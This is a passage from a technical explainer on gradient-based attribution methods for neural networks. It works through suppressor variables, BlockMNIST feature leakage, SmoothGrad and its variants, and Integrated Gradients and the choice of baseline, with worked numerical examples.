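For models with several outputs, the formula becomes A = ΣWΣₛ⁻¹, where each column of W holds the weights of one output and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies this conversion to linear decoders of brain activity to find which regions of the cortex contributed to the decoding.

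Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, call the weights a filter because the weights extract the signal from the data. The pattern describes where the signal is. When every feature has independent noise of the same size, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction, so the gradient of a linear model is a good guide to the informative features. When the noise is correlated across features, the weights have to cancel it, so their direction depends largely on the noise.

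To extend patterns to deep networks, Kindermans and colleagues estimate one for every unit. A ReLU unit needs to filter out noise only when it is active, since it outputs zero otherwise. They therefore compute a separate pattern a₊ for the inputs that activate the unit:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]·E[y])

Here x is the unit's inputs, y is its weighted sum before the ReLU, E is the average over all inputs, and E₊ is the average over inputs that activate the unit. Two methods use these patterns. PatternNet runs an ordinary backward pass with a₊ in place of each unit's weights to estimate the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution uses the element-wise product of w and a₊ to estimate how much each part of the signal contributed to the output. In the linear example, both methods give zero for x₂.

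Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG16 with patterns estimated from half of the ImageNet training images. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the inputs and measured how well a linear formula could predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the prediction should be poor. Estimates based on the weights captured some of the signal in the first layer, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. The learned patterns did far better, which suggests that the weights of a real image classifier also serve largely to cancel correlated noise.

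In a second test, they blanked out 9×9 patches of an image in order of attribution and measured how quickly the probability of the original class fell. It fell by far the fastest with PatternAttribution. But a method scores better on removal tests if it highlights suppressors, as in the example with input (2, 3), so this result cannot confirm that PatternAttribution leaves them out. The guarantee for linear models also does not extend to a whole network, because the method estimates the patterns one unit at a time and then combines them.

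Haufe and colleagues turn the third meaning of importance into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is statistically related to the class. They argue that a method needs this property if people are to use its maps to check a model against expert knowledge or discover new relationships in data. They say two later methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend patterns to nonlinear models and have the property under well-defined conditions.

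However, the requirement is too strict for features that are informative only in combination. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and let the class be their product. Neither feature alone helps predict the class, so a method that meets the requirement must mark both as unimportant, even though together they determine the class. Individual pixels may often be informative only in combination. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear data and that importance still needs a clear definition when features interact.

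### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

A suppressor has a large gradient and the model needs it, but Shah and colleagues found large gradients on features that their networks did not need at all. They built a data set called BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two 28×28 blocks stacked vertically. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square figure in every image. The signal block is at the top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

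Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy on new ones. Setting the null block to zero left the prediction unchanged for almost every image. Even so, the gradients of a convolutional network (ResNet18) and of a fully connected network highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. To test the explanation, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and were weak on the null block. The convolutional network could have ignored the digit's position, but its accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom, so it had learned to depend on position. In the corner-patch experiment, Kim and colleagues reported only that the gradient in the patch was not zero,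 which does not conflict with weak gradients on a block that never changed.

In a simplified version of the data, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 in all five positions, whichever one is nonzero. No linear model's gradient can pick out the nonzero position in each input, because the gradient is the same for every input.

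A neural network can do better. It could, for example, apply the function

ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5)

to each of the first five numbers and add up the results. This function is flat around 0 and has a slope of 1 at 1 and −1, so the gradient is nonzero only where the signal is. The network still classifies every input correctly.

Shah and colleagues prove that standard training can still end in leakage. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units, and a more general version of the data with some added noise. If training converges in this setting, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which keeps even the least clear training example as far as possible from the wrong class. They prove that at least one max-margin classifier has a gradient of the same size in every position where a signal can occur and zero everywhere else.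 They do not prove this for every max-margin classifier, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its loss, removed the leakage both here and in BlockMNIST. The ten-number example shows why. In the experiment, the alterations could change each number by up to 0.35. Changing all five relevant numbers by that amount can shift their sum by 1.75, enough to reverse the class. But the function with the flat section ignores changes of 0.35 to the empty positions, and it still gives the correct sign when the signal is reduced from 1 to 0.65. Adversarial training therefore favours a network with small gradients where there is no evidence.

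Multiplying the gradient by the input would also hide the leakage in this example, since the empty positions hold zeros, but not in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines. Shah and colleagues found leakage there with five other methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and measures the change in the output. Occlusion can show leakage even though blanking out the entire null block hardly ever changed the predicted class, because covering a patch can change the class score without changing which class scores highest.

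### Comparing the largest and smallest gradients

Real photographs do not come with a labelled null block. For these, Shah and colleagues developed a measure called DiffROAR, which adapts an earlier retraining benchmark, ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients in a trained network.
2. Make one data set that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
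3. Train a new network of the same design on each data set and measure its accuracy on new images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score means that the pixels with large gradients hold more usable information about the class.

For ordinary residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. For fully connected networks, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and close to that of a random ranking on small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

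Adversarially trained networks did much better. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, three other convolutional designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training, but about 15 after adversarial training. On SVHN, one adversarially trained network was roughly 40 points more accurate with the top 5% of pixels than with the bottom 5%.

These scores reflect the information in the pixels more than what the original network used. In the earlier example of the suppressor recorded at half strength, the model is x₁ − 2x₂ and the gradient ranks x₂ first. A new model trained only on x₂ is right 50% of the time, and one trained only on x₁ is right 69% of the time, so DiffROAR is −19 points. But the gradient is correct, and the original model needs x₂. A negative score therefore shows that the bright pixels are not the most informative ones, but it does not show that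 the network ignores them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. They built BlockMNIST partly because they could not check this assumption on ordinary photographs.

### What the gradient can still answer

Defenders of the gradient can argue that it is correct in all these examples. In BlockMNIST, the network has to respond to a digit in either block, so adding a faint stroke to the null block may well change the score. Shah and colleagues agree that this seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a reader who wants to know which part of the image led to the prediction will draw the wrong conclusion from the gradient.

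The defence is stronger for suppressors, because the model does use them. Removing x₂ because its pattern score is zero would reduce accuracy in the first example from 100% to 69%. x₂ has no information about the class on its own, but anyone who also knows x₁ can work out the class from it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study from the same line of research, treats a feature's influence on the model's decision and its relation to the class as separate notions of importance, and accepts that suppressors can influence the decision.

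Haufe and colleagues object that "using a feature" is ambiguous. If the noise η rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The model makes its output statistically independent of x₂ by giving x₂ a nonzero weight. The derivative of −1 describes how the output responds when x₂ changes and x₁ does not. A fault in the second instrument could cause such a change, but a change in the noise cannot.

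Whether the gradient is enough therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Is the gradient enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much would a small error in this reading change the score? | Yes, if the error stays within the linear region | Nothing |
| Would the prediction change without this feature? | No | A test that replaces the feature, with a stated replacement |
| Can we drop this feature from the data set? | No | A new model trained without it |
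| Is this feature related to the class? | No | The data, for example through a pattern |
| Would changing this feature in the real world change the outcome? | No | Knowledge of cause and effect |

When people act on an explanation, it matters whether a feature causes the outcome or only helps predict it. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may predict a disease from one of its symptoms. Treating the symptom would then lower the model's score without affecting the disease.

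A regulator checking a hiring model for discrimination can't tell from a nonzero gradient for group membership alone whether the model favours one group. The model may instead be using group membership to correct for a test score that overstates one group's ability. In that case, deleting group membership from the data would remove the gradient, but the test score would lead the model to overrate that group's applicants. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator needs information about the applicants and the test that shows how scores relate to ability in each group.

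## What does averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input do?

If the gradient at a single input is partly accidental because it jumps between linear regions, an average over nearby inputs should be less so. Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad for this reason. It has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the input and add independent random noise to every feature of every copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
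2. Compute the input gradient at each copy.
3. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Noise of 10–20% gave them the best-looking maps, though the ideal level varied between images. They saw little further change above 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad needs 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses 10% noise and 50 copies.

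If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 10% changes about a third of them by more than 0.1, and the copies look grainy.

If each copy's gradient is a part that all copies share plus a fluctuation that is unrelated from copy to copy, averaging n copies keeps the shared part and divides the typical size of the fluctuation by √n, which is about 7 for 50 copies. Halving the remaining fluctuation would take 200 copies, which fits the diminishing returns Smilkov and colleagues saw. Averaging would not remove a pattern that every copy shares, such as a checkerboard that strided convolution leaves at fixed positions.

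Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. They acknowledge that the sharpening may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### The gradient of a smoothed network

Let ε be a random noise vector and let E stand for the average over all such vectors. The smoothed network is the average output over noisy copies:

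f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Its gradient is exactly what SmoothGrad estimates:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad computes the input gradient of the average output over noisy copies of x, rather than of f itself. If the noise vectors stay fixed and x moves by a small amount δ, every noisy copy also moves by δ, so the average output changes by the average of ∇f(x + ε)·δ. The boundaries between linear regions don't change this result, because a random copy has zero probability of landing exactly on one and the output does not jump there.

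In the small network from the first section, the gradient jumps from (1, 2) at the input (1, 0.99) to (2, 1) at (1, 1.01). Now add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature. At (1, 0.99), the first unit's sum is 1.99, so it stays active in practically every copy and contributes (2, 1) to the gradient. The second unit's sum is 0.01, and the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14. The unit is therefore active in 52.8% of copies, where it contributes (−1, 1). The averaged gradient is

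(2, 1) + 0.528 · (−1, 1) ≈ (1.47, 1.53)

At (1, 1.01), the second unit is active in 47.2% of copies and the average gradient is (1.53, 1.47). The jump of 1 in each derivative shrinks to about 0.06. The point (1, 0.5) is far from the boundary compared with the noise, so the average there stays at almost exactly (1, 2).

These values assume infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, each averaged derivative near the boundary has a random error of about 0.07. Two runs on the same input can therefore differ by more than 0.06 unless they use the same noise vectors.

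### Averaging absolute values, squares or variances

Some versions of SmoothGrad take the absolute value or the square of each derivative before averaging, so the result is no longer the gradient of the smoothed network.

The input (0.5, 0) lies on the boundary where the first unit of the small network switches on. The gradient is (1, 2) in half of the noisy copies and (−1, 1) in nearly all the others. The signed average is (0, 1.5), but the average of the absolute values is (1, 1.5). If x₂ stays at 0, the output has a V-shaped minimum at x₁ = 0.5, so it rises whether x₁ increases or decreases. The signed average gives the slope of the smoothed output, which is flat in the x₁ direction. The absolute average shows that x₁ still affects the output.

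No function has these averages of absolute values as its gradient. For any smooth function, the derivative with respect to x₁ must change with x₂ at the same rate as the derivative with respect to x₂ changes with x₁. Near this boundary, those rates differ, because the score for x₁ is always 1 while the score for x₂ grows from 1 to 2 as x₁ increases. Taking absolute values after averaging avoids the problem, because the map then shows the size of the smoothed network's derivatives.

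The average of a squared derivative g can be split into two parts:

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)

At (0.5, 0), the squared mean of the gradient plus its variance is 0 + 1 for x₁ and 2.25 + 0.25 for x₂. A squared map thus mixes the average slope with how much the slope varies. VarGrad, a related method, keeps only the variance, which here gives (1, 0.25). In a linear model the gradient is constant, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of 0, however large its weight.

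*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* nevertheless recommends squaring the gradients before averaging them, so that they don't cancel. The noise is symmetric around the input, so effects that are the same in both directions cancel out of the signed average, as in the V-shaped example.

### Noise in the weights and softer units

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) doubt that SmoothGrad works only by averaging out jumps in the gradient. In their experiments, adding 10–20% noise moved inputs across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and accuracy fell significantly. They suggest that SmoothGrad's average also includes gradients from near this boundary, where the output is steepest. If so, this should most affect maps of the class probability, whose gradient is small when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

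NoiseGrad, a method from Bykov and colleagues, moves the decision boundary instead of the input by adding noise to the network's weights. It multiplies every weight by a random factor with mean 1 and averages the maps of the resulting networks. This average is again an exact gradient, that of the networks' average output. They recommend enough noise to remove about 5% of the network's accuracy above chance. FusionGrad adds noise to both the input and the weights, at half the usual level for each. Bykov and colleagues found that 10 noisy inputs and 10 noisy networks were enough, which amounts to 100 passes.

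In tests on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, a measure of how much the map changes when the input changes slightly fell from 0.076 for raw gradients to 0.059 with SmoothGrad and 0.022 with NoiseGrad. The faithfulness score barely changed, from 0.34 for raw gradients to 0.35 with SmoothGrad and 0.36 with NoiseGrad.

Another approach smooths the units directly and needs no random samples. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, replace each ReLU with the softplus function:

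softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

The slope of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. A smaller β makes the rise more gradual. The trained weights stay the same, and the softplus version is used only to compute the map. Dombrowski and colleagues call this β-smoothing and found that a β of about 1 works well. They also used it to recover maps that an attacker had altered. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 of each for SmoothGrad.

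They prove that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad agree for a single ReLU unit applied to the input, if the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so its average over noisy copies is the probability that the unit's sum is positive. With logistic noise, that probability is exactly the slope of a softplus. Noise of standard deviation σ corresponds to

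β ≈ 1.74 / (σ‖w‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the unit's weight vector. The second unit of the small network has weights (1, −1), so noise of 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 12.3. Using this value in both units gives (1.47, 1.53) at (1, 0.99), the same as SmoothGrad to two decimal places.

The theorem covers only one layer. In a deeper network, input noise passes through earlier layers before reaching later units, so its spread differs between units and inputs, whereas β-smoothing uses the same β everywhere. Dombrowski and colleagues report that the two methods still produce similar-looking maps for deep networks, but they observed this rather than proved it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also uses a formula to soften how units switch, which avoids repeated passes, and combines this with averaging over noise.

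### The slope of the best linear fit

The averaged gradient has a second interpretation that does not involve derivatives. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compare SmoothGrad with a variant of LIME for continuous features, which they call C-LIME. C-LIME adds the same normal noise to the input, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model to them by least squares. They prove that, with unlimited copies, both methods give feature i the score

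Cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input. For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for a least-squares slope. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, by which the covariance between a normally distributed variable and a function of it equals the variance times the function's average slope. The gradient (1.47, 1.53) at (1, 0.99) is therefore also the slope of the plane that best fits the small network's output across the noisy copies.

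Agarwal and colleagues checked this on small networks with 2 to 15 input features, where the two methods gave similar results with about 100 copies. For a photograph, C-LIME would need more copies than the image has pixel values for its fit to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad can use far fewer because each backward pass computes the derivatives for all the pixel values.

They also derive a limit on how fast the averaged gradient can change. If the raw gradient is never longer than G, then moving the input by a distance r changes the averaged gradient by at most

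c · G · r / σ

where c is a constant. Doubling the noise halves this limit, and the number of features does not matter. Agarwal and colleagues give c = 0.5, which is too small. For f(x) = |x|, the averaged gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero, although G is 1. The bound does hold with c = 0.80. For the inputs (1, 0.99) and (1, 1.01), it allows a change of 0.36. The averaged gradient actually changes by 0.08, and the raw gradient by 1.41. However, the bound applies to the exact average, so with a limited number of copies the random error comes on top.

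### Explaining a different function

The smoothed network differs from the network that made the prediction. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* calls the smoothed network a surrogate and warns that a surrogate can produce the same map for networks that behave differently.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* describes what smoothing removes by breaking the network's output down into waves. Frequency means how rapidly the output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not the spatial frequency of a map. Differentiating a wave sin(kx) multiplies its height by k, so the gradient amplifies high-frequency waves more. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then multiplies the height by e^(−k²σ²/2), which almost eliminates waves with wavelengths much shorter than σ. The combined factor is largest at k = 1/σ, so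 σ determines which frequencies dominate the map.

This can reverse a ranking. Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = sin(5x₁) + 0.2·sin(50x₂)

The first feature can raise or lower the output by up to 1, and the second by only 0.2. At the input (0, 0), the averaged gradients are:

| Noise σ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.99 | 8.82 |
| 0.1 | 4.41 | 0.00 |

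With σ = 0.1, a network that ignored x₂ would have almost the same map. *On Spectral Properties* shows that a ResNet-50's maps also vary with σ, and warns that users may be tempted to pick the σ that gives the map they expected.

The paper derives a similar filter for squared gradients, but that formula fails for this function. Squared gradients are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and their average keeps the rapid wave that the signed average removes. At σ = 0.1, the averages of the squared gradients are about 20 for x₁ and 50 for x₂.

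*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off* defines the loss of faithfulness as the squared distance between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, added up over the data. At (1, 0.99) in the small network, this distance is about 0.45. For many other methods the surrogate is only implicit, so the paper substitutes a simpler measure, the change in the map's average spatial frequency:

| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Reported change |
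|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, trained with softplus | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The first two networks were trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and the other two on the full set. By this measure, SmoothGrad alters a network's map most when the raw gradient has a lot of fine detail to remove. Grad-CAM alters the ResNet50 map far more, by 0.130.

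The substitute is a weak test of faithfulness because it compares only the amount of fine detail. A raw gradient map turned upside down would score a perfect 0, since its spatial frequencies would be unchanged, even though its attributions would be in the wrong places. The small change for the vision transformer therefore does not show that its smoothed map is faithful.

### When the local average is the better answer

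A user may care about changes too large to stay within one linear region. At (1, 0.99), the raw gradient predicts that raising or lowering x₂ by 0.1 will change the output by 0.20. Lowering it does reduce the output by 0.20, but raising it adds only 0.11. The averaged gradient predicts a change of about 0.15 in each direction, which is slightly wrong both times but gives a smaller total squared error. Agarwal and colleagues show more generally that no other linear slope fits the output better when averaged over the noise. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* similarly suggests that meaningful directions may be clearer in local averages than in the gradient at one point.

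This defence works only if the noise resembles the changes the user has in mind. Independent noise in every pixel looks like grain from a poor camera, which is very different from a change in lighting or a turned head. It also moves photographs off the data manifold, the thin part of input space that contains realistic images. *On Spectral Properties* acknowledges this limitation. The drop in accuracy that Bykov and colleagues observed also means that SmoothGrad's average includes gradients from copies that the network misclassifies. Reducing σ keeps the copies realistic but leaves more of the jumps.

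Averaging also can't help where the raw gradient is already stable. The suppressor model x₁ − x₂ has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so for any σ, SmoothGrad gives the uninformative x₂ the same score as the raw gradient does.

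## How does Integrated Gradients work, and what does the choice of baseline decide?

Averaging over nearby inputs also fails for a saturated feature, because the output is flat throughout the neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a function of one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the raw gradient and gradient × input both give the feature a score of 0, even though raising the feature from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad also gives practically 0 unless its noise is large enough to push some copies of the input below x = 1.

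### Averaging gradients along a line

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, uses the gradients between a baseline x′ and the input x. It has three steps:

1. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the input.
2. Average each partial derivative over all the points on the line.
3. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's value in the input and its value in the baseline.

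As a formula, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

This agreement holds in general and is called completeness. To prove it, let h(α) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule,

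h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of the scores. A ReLU network has no gradient on the boundaries between linear regions, but the line normally crosses each boundary at a single point, and single points do not affect an integral.

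For the small network from the first section, take the input (1, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0). The second ReLU unit is active along the whole line, but the first unit's sum, 2.5α − 1, becomes positive only at α = 0.4. The gradient is therefore (−1, 1) on the first 40% of the line and (1, 2) on the rest, and the average is

0.4 · (−1, 1) + 0.6 · (1, 2) = (0.2, 1.6)

Multiplying the average gradients by the differences between input and baseline (1 and 0.5) gives scores of (0.2, 0.8). They sum to 1, which is the output for the input (1) minus the output for the baseline (0).

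Gradient × input gave (1, 1) here and left the first unit's bias of −1 unassigned. Integrated Gradients divides that bias between the features, subtracting 0.8 from x₁'s score and 0.2 from x₂'s. The bias keeps the first unit switched off for 40% of the line, which removes the 0.4 · (2, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.2) it would have contributed there. In a ReLU network without biases, a line from zero stays in one linear region, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient × input. With biases, the scores depend on linear regions far from the input, where realistic images may never fall.

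Completeness lets a user read the scores as shares of the output. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs contributed −3%. The scores also revealed faults in two other networks. In another chemistry network, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because a design flaw prevented the network from telling them apart. A network that sorts questions by type had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

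### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could separate a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or from unrealistic test images. They therefore justified their method with axioms, properties that any attribution method should have. Besides completeness, these are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The raw gradient fails this in the saturation example. A second part, also called the dummy axiom, requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output.
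- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. Methods that use only the gradients of the whole network satisfy this, whereas DeepLIFT, which passes finite differences back through the layers, can fail it.
- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

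To justify Integrated Gradients over other methods, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. A path method accumulates gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. The route need not be straight, but the paper argues that the straight line is the only single route that satisfies symmetry.

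*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the first claim does not follow from the theorem cited for it. That theorem comes from economics, where it describes how to divide a project's cost among its participants. It assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions need not hold for a neural network, because its output can fall when a feature's value rises, and attributions can be negative.

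Without these assumptions, the axioms also permit routes that double back. For f = x₁x₂ on inputs between 0 and 1, one such route runs from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1) to the input (0.5, 0.5). It gives x₁ a score of −0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.75. These sum correctly to 0.25, but x₁'s score is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.125.

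Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. They prove that the methods satisfying all the axioms are exactly the weighted averages of path methods in which no feature reverses direction along the path. The proof covers functions with continuous gradients, and they extend it to ReLU networks under some conditions.

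This is still a large family. The small network shows how much its members can differ between the same baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5):

| Route | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of these two routes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight line | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All four pairs of scores are complete, so completeness cannot show which one is right. The average in the third row comes from the Shapley–Shubik method, which considers every order of changing the features one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this method also satisfies their axioms, but it is impractical for images because there are too many possible orders. They compare the two methods on f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all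 along the path from the baseline, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. They say that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

Symmetry rules out fewer methods than it seems to, because it applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that other single-route methods also satisfy all the axioms, though these methods are less simple. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives further sets of axioms meant to single out Integrated Gradients. None of the axioms above determines the baseline, since Integrated Gradients satisfies them whichever baseline the user chooses.

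### The baseline sets the question

Suppose the two features of the small network are pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The input (1, 0.5) is then a white pixel next to a grey one. The scores depend heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Scores of (x₁, x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

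With the black baseline, the scores explain why the output is 1 instead of 0, and they attribute most of the difference to x₂ being brighter than black. With the white baseline, they explain why the output is 1 instead of 2, and they attribute all of the difference to x₂ being darker than white. The sign of x₂'s score changes, but both explanations are correct. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a map. Sarpong and Commey likewise list the reference among the assumptions that a study should report.

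The formula multiplies by the difference between a feature's value and its baseline value, so a feature always scores 0 when the two are equal, as x₁ does with the white baseline and x₂ with the grey one. With the usual black baseline, black pixels score 0, just as in gradient × input. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, the map therefore cannot show that dark feathers help a network recognise a blackbird.

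Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good baseline should give a network output close to zero, so that the scores account for nearly all of the output for the actual input. It should also contain no signal, because a tiny, carefully designed change to an image can lower a class score to zero while the object remains clearly visible. If that image were the baseline, the scores would reflect the designed change instead of the object. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for photographs and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it.

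What counts as "no signal" depends on the data, however. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to the question of what it means for a feature to be missing, and compares several candidates on image classifiers. Each has a different blind spot:

- **A constant colour** gives a score of 0 to every pixel of that colour.
- **A blurred copy of the image** gives low scores to uniform areas, such as a clear sky, because blurring hardly changes them.
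- **Random noise** rarely matches a pixel exactly, but its grain can enter the map through the differences. Sundararajan and colleagues found that black may give cleaner edges.
- **The average of the training data** gives a score of 0 to any feature with a typical value, even if the network relies on it.

A black photograph is also unlike anything in most training sets, so the network's output there may be arbitrary. Expected Gradients, which Erion and co-workers proposed in 2021, avoids this by using real training examples as baselines and averaging the resulting scores:

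EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; X′)]

where X′ is a randomly chosen training example. The scores sum to the output at x minus the average output over the baselines. They explain how the input differs from typical data instead of how it differs from darkness.

Averaging the scores from several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. In the small network, averaging the scores from the black and white baselines gives (0.1, −0.1), which sums to 0, whereas the grey baseline halfway between them gives (0.5, 0). The positive and negative scores for x₂ largely cancel, so its average is small even though its score is large against each baseline. For photographs, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant backgrounds. One likely reason is that an input's background differs from those of most training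 images, so its pixels rarely match the baseline's.

Some subjects have a natural baseline. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites a particle-physics study in which baselines drawn from background events gave more meaningful attributions than zeros. A physicist looking for an unusual collision wants to know what distinguishes it from ordinary ones, so ordinary collisions make a suitable baseline.

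### How many steps the calculation needs

A computer approximates the average along the line with gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 4 and a black baseline, the small network's scores at (1, 0.5) are (0.5, 0.875). They sum to 1.375 instead of 1 because only one of the four points falls before the first unit switches on, so the first region is weighted as 25% of the line instead of 40%. The error in the sum is at most 2.5/m here, so 300 steps bring it below 0.01.

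Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its output was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output and adding steps if the two differ. This check can miss errors that cancel out, such as a score that is 0.1 too high for one pixel and 0.1 too low for another.

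Evenly spaced steps can also be inefficient. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the output may change rapidly on a short part of the line and then level off. If 90% of the change happens on 2% of the line, only one of 50 steps may fall there.

### How noise enters along the path

An average over many points might seem to remove the noise in raw gradients. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so large positive and negative scores can build up where the output barely changes. The small network shows this at two nearly identical inputs, with a black baseline:

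| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1.98 | (0.33, 1.65) |
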